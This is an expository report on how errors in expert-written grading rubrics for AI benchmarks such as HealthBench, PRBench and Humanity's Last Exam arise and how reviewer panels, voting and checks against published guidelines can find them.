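# Auditing the accuracy of expert-written grading criteria at scale

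## What does it mean for an expert-written grading criterion to be wrong?

Developers of AI language models test them on many tasks that have no single correct answer, such as a request for medical advice. To grade the replies, they often hire specialists to write a rubric for each task. A rubric is a list of statements, called criteria, each worth some number of points. Another language model, the grader, then decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Developers also train models on these scores, so a criterion can affect how a model behaves. Some criteria are wrong, and a reply that follows good practice loses points on them. An audit is a search for these criteria, which an expert then adjudicates by deciding whether to keep, change or remove each disputed one.

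The best-known medical collection is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for an open-source version of the test. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 48,562 physician-written criteria. A physician who spent five minutes on each would need about 4,000 hours to review them all.

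### How criteria become a score

Each HealthBench conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, but never zero. Points are positive if the criterion describes something the reply should contain and negative if it describes something to avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 AI-written summaries from Google's search results, found 2 to 48 criteria per item, with a median of 12. About 30% of those criteria described content to avoid.

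The grader takes one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met". On a negative criterion "met" means that the fault is there, so a good reply should come back as "not met". That is easy to get backwards, and HealthBench's grading prompt, which Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, reproduce, covers it with two examples. The score for one conversation is then:

score = points of all the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points in the rubric

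Negative criteria can reduce the points a reply earns but are not counted in the total points possible. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant. Their paper, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, prints four criteria for a conversation with a clinician whose haemophilia patient has a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. A reply gets +10 for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and +8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call anyone. On these four criteria it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

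*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes HealthBench's official protocol as letting a single conversation keep such a negative score. Only the average over all conversations has to lie between 0 and 1. The pseudocode of Ravichandran and colleagues instead raises every negative score to zero, so the reply above gets the same score as one that merely earned no points.

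In training, much the same sum becomes the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, multiply each criterion's weight by the reply's result on it and add up the products. The training algorithm adjusts the policy, the model in training, to make high-reward replies more likely. This works quite well. Mehta and colleagues, who work for a company that sells expert-written data, trained a small model on rubric rewards for instruction-following tasks, and the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose by 15.5 percentage points. There is no reason to expect the algorithm to be less effective at training a model to meet a wrong criterion.

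### Kinds of criterion error

A criterion error is a defect in the criterion itself rather than in how a grader applies it. Hisada and colleagues documented many such errors while adapting 79 HealthBench consultations for use in Japan. They had physicians check every criterion and recorded the defects already in the original. Their cases show which defects exist but provide little evidence of how common each one is, because the team did not draw the consultations at random.

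The most obvious kind of wrong criterion is one that rests on a false claim. One user asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. A criterion gave 2 points for "a concise answer that an unknown herb mix can cure migraines". The physicians changed the 2 points to a penalty.

A criterion can be correct when it is written and become wrong when medical guidance changes. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench query in which an emergency physician wants to confirm the new updates to the guidelines on adult cardiac arrest. A criterion for that query might give points for the steps in the edition then in force. If a later edition changed those steps, the criterion would become wrong even though its wording had stayed the same. Hisada and colleagues cite Japan's 2025 hypertension guideline and its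 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination as material that needs this kind of upkeep.

Other advice is valid in only one country. HealthBench includes a chest-pain consultation from Brazil, and its 9-point criterion for calling an ambulance names the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues had a language model translate the conversation and rubric into Japanese, then collected 54 replies from 18 models. None of the replies met the criterion, but 48 of them did after physicians revised it to include 119, the Japanese emergency number. Whether a criterion is wrong can therefore depend on where it is used.

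An over-specific criterion asks for something reasonable in too narrow a form. The haemophilia rubric gives 10 points to a reply that says to call for help in its first one or two sentences, and none to a reply that says so in its fourth. A physician could defend this rule because order matters in an emergency, but it would be hard to defend in a conversation about routine cholesterol tests. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, use the label "misaligned/rigid" for such criteria and for those that contain an incorrect assumption.

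Sometimes a criterion is wrong because it relies on an assumption it doesn't state. The haemophilia rubric awards 8 points for a specific dose of clotting factor, but the user gave neither the type of haemophilia nor its severity. The assistant replied that treatment depends on both, and received no points. The grader can't tell from the criterion whether a list of doses for each type would have been enough. Assumptions about what the user wants can cause similar problems. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would give points for beginners' vocabulary lists.

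Contradictions tend to appear when a rubric combines criteria from several physicians. A breastfeeding mother on the antidepressant sertraline asked how to feel less groggy. Her rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose when fatigue builds up, but took away 10 for recommending such changes without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first. A reply that sent her to the psychiatrist could still lose 8 points under another criterion, which penalized suggesting that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider. One criterion gave 5 points for advising caffeine, and another took away 9. The physicians in Japan changed the dose-splitting criterion to a 10-point penalty and added a daily limit to the caffeine advice.

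A reversed sign is the easiest defect to recognise when reading a criterion. In one example, a user asked whether to call an air ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure. One criterion subtracted 8 points from a reply that explained what to do as help arrives: follow the dispatcher's instructions, keep the patient monitored and stay on the line. The physicians changed the score from −8 to +8.

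A criterion can also be defective without containing false or outdated medicine. Hisada and colleagues found one that reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." They also found pairs of criteria in which a positive one rewards a piece of advice and a negative one penalizes its absence, so one omission counts twice. Dixit and Hosseini studied criteria that give full points for "at least one of the following". They split these into separate items and had the same grader rescore the same replies. In a later HealthBench set, scores on conversations with such criteria fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the models involved. But Dixit and Hosseini concede that the physician may have meant "at least one of", in which case the criterion is not wrong.

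A criterion's weight can also be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks gave more points to less essential requirements. They judged what was essential using five expert personas that a language model invented for each task, so the finding is a model's opinion of human weights, and human experts would need to confirm it.

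### Disagreement and missing criteria

Not every disputed criterion is wrong. The useful test is whether a competent specialist who has seen the objection and the evidence would still stand by the criterion. In a rubric on leg cramps, reviewers for Hisada and colleagues doubted the evidence behind a 7-point penalty for suggesting cold and behind 5 points for naming low calcium, magnesium or potassium as a cause. The group kept both criteria with a note. Informed physicians can disagree about such questions even when they have seen the same evidence. But nobody would defend the 8-point penalty for staying on the line with the dispatcher.

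Votes are a poor substitute for that test. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether model replies met criteria that physicians had already agreed on. The physicians still split on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed about whether the reply met the criterion, and the truth of the criterion was not in question. Differences in individual strictness and in the criterion used explained little of the disagreement. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. This suggests that some apparent disputes about medicine arise because the conversation contains too little information about the patient. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement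 has no known cause.

Agreement does not make a criterion true either. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object that medical AI treats human opinion as ground truth even where better evidence exists, a habit that evidence-based medicine set out to break in the 1990s. *GAPS* (2025), which promotes a rival benchmark with criteria generated from guidelines, argues more narrowly that HealthBench does not link its criteria to the medical evidence, so a reader cannot tell a guideline's recommendation from one physician's preference.

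A rubric can also fail because it lacks a criterion. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert a single clinical error into each of a set of replies to HealthBench questions and change nothing else. They then scored both versions with the same rubric and grader. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the score often stayed the same. In one pair, the altered reply gave a hundred times the safe dose, and no criterion covered the dose. Every criterion in such a rubric may be correct, so rechecking them one by one will not reveal the gap. Fixing it requires writing a new criterion, which is a separate task from auditing the existing ones.

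The same study shows why rubrics should include factual criteria despite the risk of getting them wrong. In a separate test with model-written rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check specific medical facts, and the share of tied scores among the hardest pairs of correct and false answers rose from 3.6% to 39%. Criteria that state a definite fact are especially useful for telling correct answers from false ones, but they are also the ones that a new guideline can make false.

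### Why a low score does not show what went wrong

Suppose a rubric has four positive criteria, worth 7, 5, 4 and 4 points, and a grader marks a reply as meeting all but the 7-point one. The reply scores 13/20, or 0.65. If the criterion is sound and the reply left out something the patient needed, this is a model error. If the reply included it but the grader didn't recognise the wording, this is a grader error. If the criterion requires something that no careful physician would now advise, this is a criterion error. The score is 0.65 in all three cases, but the remedy for a model error is more training, for a grader error a better grader, and for a criterion error a corrected rubric. To tell them apart, someone who knows the medicine has to read the criterion, the reply and the grader's verdict together.

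Grader errors are common enough to matter here. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies a second time against unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts differed. Some cases are also hard to classify as grader error or criterion error. Mehta and colleagues had a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration", and their grader failed a poem for the words "his heart". That verdict was unreasonable, but they fixed the problem by rewriting the criterion to explain what poetic alliteration is, and the verdicts were then correct.

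Now suppose the 7-point criterion requires a treatment that the current guideline no longer recommends. Response A gives the current treatment and meets every other criterion. Response B gives the old treatment and leaves out follow-up.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the old treatment | 7 | not met | met |
| Names the signs that call for urgent care | 5 | met | met |
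| Asks about other medicines | 4 | met | met |
| Explains the follow-up | 4 | met | not met |
| Score on the original rubric | | 13/20 = 0.65 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Score without the wrong criterion | | 13/13 = 1.00 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Score if the criterion names the current treatment | | 20/20 = 1.00 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

The original rubric scores Response B, the worse answer, 0.15 higher than Response A. Removing the incorrect criterion puts Response A ahead by 0.31, and correcting it instead puts Response A ahead by 0.55. Some training methods compare each reply's score with the average for replies to the same prompt, which is 0.725 on the original rubric. Response B scores above that average and Response A below it, so such training makes answers like B more likely. Further training favors answers that score even higher than B, and an answer can only score 20 out of 20 on this rubric by recommending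 the old treatment and doing everything else well.

Average scores can hide wrong criteria. Hisada and colleagues compared translated rubrics with versions their physicians had adapted to Japan. The mean score over 18 models was only 0.027 higher with the adapted rubrics, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Yet 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, even though the replies were identical. Many of the rewordings had nothing to do with errors, so this figure doesn't measure how many criteria were wrong, but it is well above the 7.3% of verdicts that flipped from repeated grading alone. In a leaderboard, a wrong reward in one conversation and a wrong penalty in another partly cancel. They cancel less in training, which compares replies to the same prompt, because the wrong criterion decides which reply wins.

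### Flags, precision and recall

Nobody can recheck tens of thousands of criteria with equal care, so an audit flags those that may be wrong and sends them to an expert. A flagged criterion counts as an error only if adjudication confirms it.

Precision and recall measure how well an audit flags wrong criteria. Precision is the share of flagged criteria that experts confirm as wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong criteria that the audit flags. If 40 of 1,000 criteria are wrong, and an audit flags 50, of which experts confirm 30, its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. Experts waste time on sound criteria when precision is low, and wrong criteria stay in use when recall is low. Precision can be calculated from the experts' review of the flagged criteria. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the total number of wrong criteria, which nobody knows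 beforehand in a real rubric.

There are four main ways to decide what to flag:

- Further experts read the criteria that a colleague wrote and mark those they would not accept.
- Reviewers check a criterion against a named passage in a guideline, paper or other authoritative source, a step that goes by the name of grounding.
- A language model reads the criteria and raises disputes, which experts then settle.
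- Auditors begin with the criteria that strong models fail, on the theory that when a very capable model misses a criterion, the criterion may be at fault.

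## Do second and third experts catch wrong criteria?

The most familiar way to check a specialist's criterion is to ask a second specialist whether they would endorse it. A third person or a panel then settles any objections. Several teams that built large rubric collections have done this and report how many criteria the second specialist objected to. It is much harder to find out how many wrong criteria the second specialist accepted.

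### One protocol from start to finish

Hisada and colleagues audited HealthBench's physician-written criteria and Japanese versions that a language model drafted from them. They describe their review in unusual detail.

They first matched cases to physicians, giving each of five specialists 10 to 20 consultations, some from the specialist's own field and some general. One specialist edited the whole rubric for a case, about 13 criteria, because the criteria depend on one another and several editors might introduce contradictions. There is little evidence that matching by specialty helps. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench physicians disagreed just as often when grading replies within their own specialty as outside it. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

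For every criterion, the specialist compared the original, a plain translation and the model's draft, which cited its sources. The specialist then adopted one of the Japanese versions, rewrote the criterion or deleted it, and noted a brief reason. Two other physicians who had not worked on the case independently reviewed the result. They rated each criterion as having no issue or needing a minor fix, a major fix or deletion. In the same sitting, they graded a model's reply against the rubric, which is a good way to find criteria that look reasonable but are impossible to apply.

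Two reviewers who disagree are tied, so a protocol like this needs a third reader or a panel to decide. Here a group of the study's authors, led by its physicians, resolved every flag. Such a group can keep, rewrite or delete a criterion. It can also split a criterion that bundles two requirements, so that a reply meeting one of them gets some credit, or merge two criteria that reward the same thing. Over the whole project, the team deleted 18 criteria, added 10 and changed the points on 14.

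Both reviewers approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria they rated, and at least one flagged the other 65 (6.4%). Most flags concerned a criterion's structure, medical accuracy, wording or points. More than a third of the issues the team corrected were defects in the original HealthBench rubrics, so fresh readers can find errors the original writers missed.

The two reviewers gave matching ratings on 93.7% of criteria, almost entirely because they both approved 93.6%. They gave the same adverse rating to only about one criterion in the set. Two reviewers who each flagged 3% of the criteria at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement may be over severity, with one reviewer asking for a minor fix and the other for a major one. Even so, requiring both reviewers to raise the same objection would have discarded nearly every flag. The adjudicators changed 74 criteria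 at this stage, which suggests that they took objections from a single reviewer seriously.

These changes affected scoring. When the team regraded the same replies, 28.3% of verdicts flipped on criteria changed at this stage, compared with 10.7% on criteria that the model had only retranslated.

### What reviewers should see, and when

Blinding hides information that could sway a reviewer but has no bearing on whether a criterion is right. Hisada and colleagues hid where each text came from. A reviewer who knew that a colleague had written one criterion and a language model another might trust the first and search the second for faults. The blinded reviewers flagged 14.1% of the plain translations that specialists had kept, 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites and 5.0% of the model drafts that specialists had adopted. The specialists chose which criteria to rewrite, probably the difficult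 ones, so these rates don't show that the model wrote better criteria than the physicians did.

Blinding to authorship does not prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The specialists in Japan adopted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. The drafts may have been good, or accepting a fluent draft may have been easier than thinking of an alternative. The team gave anchoring as a reason for bringing in fresh reviewers but did not measure its effect. The fresh reviewers also read a finished criterion before forming a view, so they too could anchor on it.

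In a stricter design, experts first give their own answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of language models on women's health, four to six experts wrote reference answers to each question without seeing one another's responses. An auditor could similarly ask a reviewer what dose they would advise before showing them a criterion that names one. This takes longer, and it would be pointless for a criterion such as "uses plain language".

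A dispute over a criterion can also anchor reviewers. Suppose a language model objects that a criterion's dose is out of date and cites a guideline. A reviewer who reads the objection first is likely to judge it by whether it sounds plausible, which fluent objections usually do. If the reviewer first learns that a senior colleague has confirmed the dose, they may assume the model is mistaken. It is safer for the reviewer to record a verdict on the criterion alone, then read the objection, the evidence and the author's reasons, and record a second verdict. The reviewer needs to see the author's reasons because they may explain a requirement that looks arbitrary.

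Keeping both verdicts also lets an auditor estimate how strong the anchoring is by attaching invented objections to some sound criteria and counting how often reviewers accept them. If reviewers often do, their agreement with real objections is weak evidence that those objections are correct.

### When an expert objects to 6% of the criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger check in law and finance. It published 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, which 182 professionals wrote for the data company Scale AI. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric and sent feedback to its author. Software checked the criteria against the project's design standards, and staff read a random subset by hand. Experts who had not written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" with a short written reason, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

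If the 6.1% rate held for all 19,356 criteria, experts would object to about 1,180 of them. The number of wrong criteria could be higher or lower. Reviewers gave a single mark for whether a criterion was accurate, well constructed and relevant, so "disagree" could mean that they thought it was false or that they thought it was true but trivial. The reviewer may also be mistaken. Unless the disputed criteria are adjudicated, we can't tell from the 6.1% what share of the flagged criteria are wrong.

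The 93.9% doesn't establish that the other criteria are correct either. An expert who learned the same outdated rule as the author will agree with a criterion based on it, and an expert who is reading quickly may agree too. Badly structured criteria can also survive the whole process. One published rubric, about keeping a bank's liquid assets above the legal minimum, gives 10 points to a reply that states all four steps on a list and none to a reply that states three, even though the project's own standards require a criterion to test only one thing.

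Experts agree less when they apply criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade the same replies, and their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians in Japan reached 0.51 on a similar task. Experts can therefore approve a high share of criteria and still disagree a lot about what those criteria require.

### How OpenAI validated HealthBench's criteria

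OpenAI has published two smaller collections that were validated more closely than the full HealthBench. One, HealthBench Consensus, uses 34 criteria that recur across 3,671 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes it as containing only "highly validated criteria". A short list of criteria is practical to check closely, since each one applies to many conversations.

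But when Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify these criteria as factual, procedural or normative, the majority vote put about 70% in the normative group. The figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately. The criteria cover seeking missing context, referring emergencies and expressing uncertainty, among other things. Physicians who agree that a reply should ask about missing information may still disagree about a dose. Selecting such criteria produces a small collection with few disputes but leaves the many thousands of criteria written for individual cases unchanged.

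In the other collection, HealthBench Professional, every case was reviewed. OpenMFM's slide deck for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes three phases. First, a physician held a conversation with a model, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. A second physician then independently reviewed realism, difficulty and rubric quality. A final adjudication settled ambiguities and confirmed that the material was clinically accurate. At least three physicians therefore handled every example.

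OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidates (3.5%). It deliberately favoured difficult tasks, so the rejection rate can't be used to estimate how many rubrics were wrong. Some apparent errors remained after the process. Kaul and Khurshid later found that 28 of the 1,135 criteria contradicted guidelines.

HealthBench Professional also contains a second opinion, because specialists in the relevant field wrote their own replies to the tasks, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. *MDIA* (2026), by employees of a company that sells a competing medical system, reports that these replies scored an average of 0.437 out of 1 on criteria written by other physicians. A missing point doesn't mean that the specialist rejected it, since busy physicians write briefly. But any 10-point criterion that a well-matched specialist contradicted while writing independently is worth checking.

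### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' verdicts on HealthBench replies to test whether a few careless or unusually strict physicians caused most disputes. If so, an auditor could remove those physicians and trust the rest. The test used a statistical model that divides the variation in "met" and "not met" verdicts into a part due to the physician, a part due to the criterion and a remainder.

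| Source of variation in verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, at the level of the case | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that physicians differed little in overall strictness. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement does not come from a small group of bad graders who could be excluded.

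The 81.8% includes both disagreement about particular cases and ordinary variation in whether replies meet a criterion, so it is not the share of disagreement that difficult cases cause. In a separate analysis of disagreement itself, the choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, depending on the statistical model.

These physicians were grading replies, not judging whether the criteria were true, so an auditor cannot use their disagreement to estimate how many criteria are wrong. The study does show a practical problem with small panels. The median case had two graders, so a typical disagreement was one against one, with no majority.

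### An audit that left a quarter of its items undecided

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these expert reviews to publish its undecided items. It audited the questions, reference answers and worked solutions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions contributed by specialists in many subjects. Each question has one reference answer, which works like a rubric with a single criterion. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models.

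Reviewers judged the question, answer and solution separately, rating each as valid, invalid or uncertain. Separate judgments help because a correct answer can come with a faulty solution, and an answer can look wrong only because the question omits an assumption. In the first stage, outside experts reviewed each part, and several language models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then considered the reviews and the models' attempts, and kept an item unchanged only if they found no problem with its question or answer. They kept 668 items (27%) unchanged.

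Two expert teams independently repaired each item that had a fixable flaw. They revised the question, then the solution, then the answer, while preserving what the item was meant to test. Language models suggested further repairs. The in-house experts chose one version or combined several, and certified 1,143 revised items, or 46% of the exam.

That leaves 689 items, or 28%, that the experts could not settle. Zhai and colleagues released these with labels for the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Many were uncertain because the team lacked the expertise or a reliable way to check them. The team had limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. If the only options had been "right" and "wrong", the experts would have had to guess on all 689.

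Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only notation or the worked solution, which graders don't normally use, rather than correcting a wrong answer. About half of the items that failed the first stage had valid answers. In biology and medicine, 38% of the answers to those items were invalid, and nearly all the answer defects in the revised items were incorrect answers.

Some revisions are also open to argument. In one technique, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The reference answer was less than 1, because computer chips perform the two calculations slightly differently. The adjudicators changed it to exactly 1, since the difference comes from the hardware, not the theory. An engineer who had measured this rate on real hardware might still defend the original answer.

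Zhai and colleagues point out that models score much higher after the corrections. On items with a revised question or answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. This would be stronger evidence that the corrections are right if the audit had not used models. Changing reference answers to match models' usual answers would raise their scores even if some of the changes were mistakes. The experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' answers.

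### The arithmetic of voting

More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer judges a criterion correctly 80% of the time. A majority of three is correct if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the panel is right 89.6% of the time. With five such reviewers, this rises to 94.2%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

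Suppose all the reviewers share a misconception that makes them wrong on a tenth of the criteria. For each reviewer's overall accuracy to stay at 80%, they must be right on 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%, of the rest. A majority of three is correct on 96.6% of those, which gives 0.9 × 0.966, or about 87%, overall. Adding reviewers improves accuracy only on the criteria where their errors are independent.

| Reviewers | Independent errors | Shared misconception on a tenth of criteria |
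|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Upper limit | 100% | 90% |

Seven reviewers with the shared misconception do only as well as three without it. No panel of such reviewers, however large, can exceed 90%.

Overall accuracy is also a misleading target for an audit, because most criteria are probably sound. If 50 of 1,000 criteria are wrong, and reviewers independently judge both sound and wrong criteria correctly 80% of the time, the result depends heavily on how many reviewers must object before the audit flags a criterion.

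| Rule for flagging | Wrong criteria flagged | Sound criteria flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects, working alone | 40 of 50 | 190 | 17% |
| Any of three objects | about 50 of 50 | 464 | 10% |
| At least two of three object | 45 of 50 | 99 | 31% |
| All three object | 26 of 50 | 8 | 77% |

It makes sense to review a criterion after a single objection if adjudicators have time to examine every one. If votes remove criteria automatically, requiring experts to agree protects correct criteria but leaves more of the wrong ones in place.

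Real reviewers reject sound criteria less often than the reviewers in the table. The experts whom Akyürek and colleagues employed objected to only 6.1% of criteria, so they can't have been rejecting a fifth of the sound ones. They raised few false alarms, but they could still have missed most of the errors.

Shared misconceptions are worse for an audit than the 90% ceiling suggests. A criterion is often wrong because its author believed something false, and other experts with the same training are likely to believe it too. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong criteria rest on false beliefs that every reviewer shares. The panel can then find at most 20 of the 50, a recall of 40%, even if it judges 97% of all the criteria correctly.

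### Can discussion or evidence break a shared error?

Experts can also discuss a criterion before voting, which this arithmetic leaves out. If only one of three reviewers has read a new trial that overturns a treatment, the other two can outvote her. In a discussion, she can show them the trial and change their minds, which is a good reason to send a lone objection to adjudication.

Discussion works less well when nobody on the panel knows about the trial. Three physicians who all learned the old rule will agree with each other, and talking may only make them more confident. Discussion can also spread an error if a senior physician speaks first and the others defer. Having everyone write down a verdict before the meeting reduces that risk.

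Reviewers with different training may help catch wrong criteria. The physicians who worked with Hisada and colleagues practise in a different health system from most of HealthBench's rubric writers, and they found defects in the original rubrics. But any attentive reader could have noticed many of those defects, such as an unfinished sentence or a penalty for good first-aid advice. The project is therefore only weak evidence that outsiders can correct beliefs that a whole group of experts shares. It also had no independent answer key, so it couldn't measure whether discussion made the physicians more accurate or only made them agree more.

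If the whole panel shares a misconception, the correction has to come from outside the panel. A current guideline can correct it if someone checks the criterion against the guideline even though nobody has objected.

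## Can published literature settle whether a criterion is right?

Checking criteria against published sources can catch errors that a whole panel of experts shares. Researchers have checked physicians' criteria and the reference answers to a difficult exam this way, and found conflicts in both. But when a criterion and a source conflict, either may be wrong, so an expert still has to decide.

### From a criterion to a passage

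Grounding takes five steps:

1. Isolate the factual claim. The sign of the points is part of it: the 8-point penalty for telling a caller to stay on the line with the dispatcher implies that this is bad advice.
2. Retrieve an authoritative source that covers the right country, period and kind of patient.
3. Quote the relevant passage word for word, so that someone else can check the reading.
4. Classify the claim as supported, contradicted, absent or unsettled. "Absent" means that the source does not address the claim, and "unsettled" means that the source reports missing or conflicting evidence.
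5. Send contradicted claims to an expert for adjudication.

A question from Humanity's Last Exam shows why the choice of source matters. It asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked this against the official standard, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its account. FutureHouse read the one-hour limit as applying only to single-dose vials, which would mean that pharmacists must use an ampule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects the mistake came from a slide shown at a California pharmacy board meeting that can seem to extend the limit to ampules. AI research tools that find the slide often repeat the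 one-hour answer. An auditor who relied on the slide would have marked the reference answer as supported.

An expert has to make the final decision because automated auditors flag too much. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes this experience with a test of 436 textbook problems that researchers adapted with the help of language models. When a check flagged an item, an expert decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove it, and every repaired item went through all the checks again. Repeating the checks would also suit grounding, since an expert who corrects a dose can introduce a new mistake.

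### 28 contradictions in HealthBench Professional

Kaul and Khurshid examined all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, where at least three physicians worked on every example. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to set aside the criteria about non-medical matters, such as formatting or asking for context, and checked these by hand. They then used the same model to compare each of the other 985 criteria, in several steps, with a guideline or similar document.

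| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline does not address it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
| The criterion is not clinical | 150 | |

The 28 contradictions, 2.8% of the criteria, are best treated as a short list for experts to review rather than as an error rate. After inspecting the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid presume that at most 3% of the grounding decisions, about 30, are wrong. The number of real contradictions could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every mistake were a false alarm, to 58, if every mistake were a contradiction that the model had put in another category. The true number is probably well inside that range, but the paper does not report that specialists adjudicated the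 28, which could have narrowed it. Some of the physicians may also have departed from a guideline for good reason.

Kaul and Khurshid wanted to know what physicians rely on when they write criteria, and were not looking for errors. Allowing for mistakes, they estimate that 86% of the criteria are supported. They contrast this with estimates from large studies that physicians follow guidelines in only about 55% to 60% of actual care. The comparison is loose, since one figure counts criteria and the other counts treatment. Still, Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians given an abstract grading task defer to documents instead of drawing on the full range of their experience.

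If they are right, grounding is a weaker test than the 86% suggests. When a physician copies a recommendation from a guideline, checking the criterion against that guideline shows only that the physician copied it correctly, not that the recommendation is good. Grounding is more informative when the auditor uses a newer edition or a source that the physician did not consult.

### Contradicted answers in Humanity's Last Exam

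FutureHouse's ampule example comes from its larger 2025 audit. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The question writers, mostly academics, had supplied the reference answers. FutureHouse checked these answers with its literature-searching agent, Crow, and independent subject experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

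FutureHouse estimates that 29% of answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, directly conflict with peer-reviewed literature. On 321 questions, that would be about 93 answers. The margin covers only statistical uncertainty, not the possibility that auditors misread a paper or missed a better one. The 29% also combines the work of the agent and the experts, so it cannot be used to determine how many of the agent's flags the experts upheld.

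The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes answers that conflict with the literature as wrong. This is fair for some questions. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer is oganesson. Scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. Papers that list the noble gases in terrestrial matter, including one from 2002, leave it out.

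Another of FutureHouse's examples is less convincing. The question is which of several foods researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse found a study of stomach contents that reported aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar, and a review that mentioned nectar only for related insects. It considered the answer "widely contradicted". Yet a single recorded observation would make the answer true, and FutureHouse concedes that there may be one that a keyword search can't find. Under the five steps, this answer belongs with the absent claims, because nobody had shown that snakeflies never feed on nectar.

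The exam's rules made such cases more likely. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required questions to resist simple internet searches and accepted answers from unpublished research. An auditor who searches the literature will find no support for an unpublished finding, however sound it is. The rules could also let real errors through. FutureHouse points out that reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes, which is little time to find and read a pharmaceutical standard.

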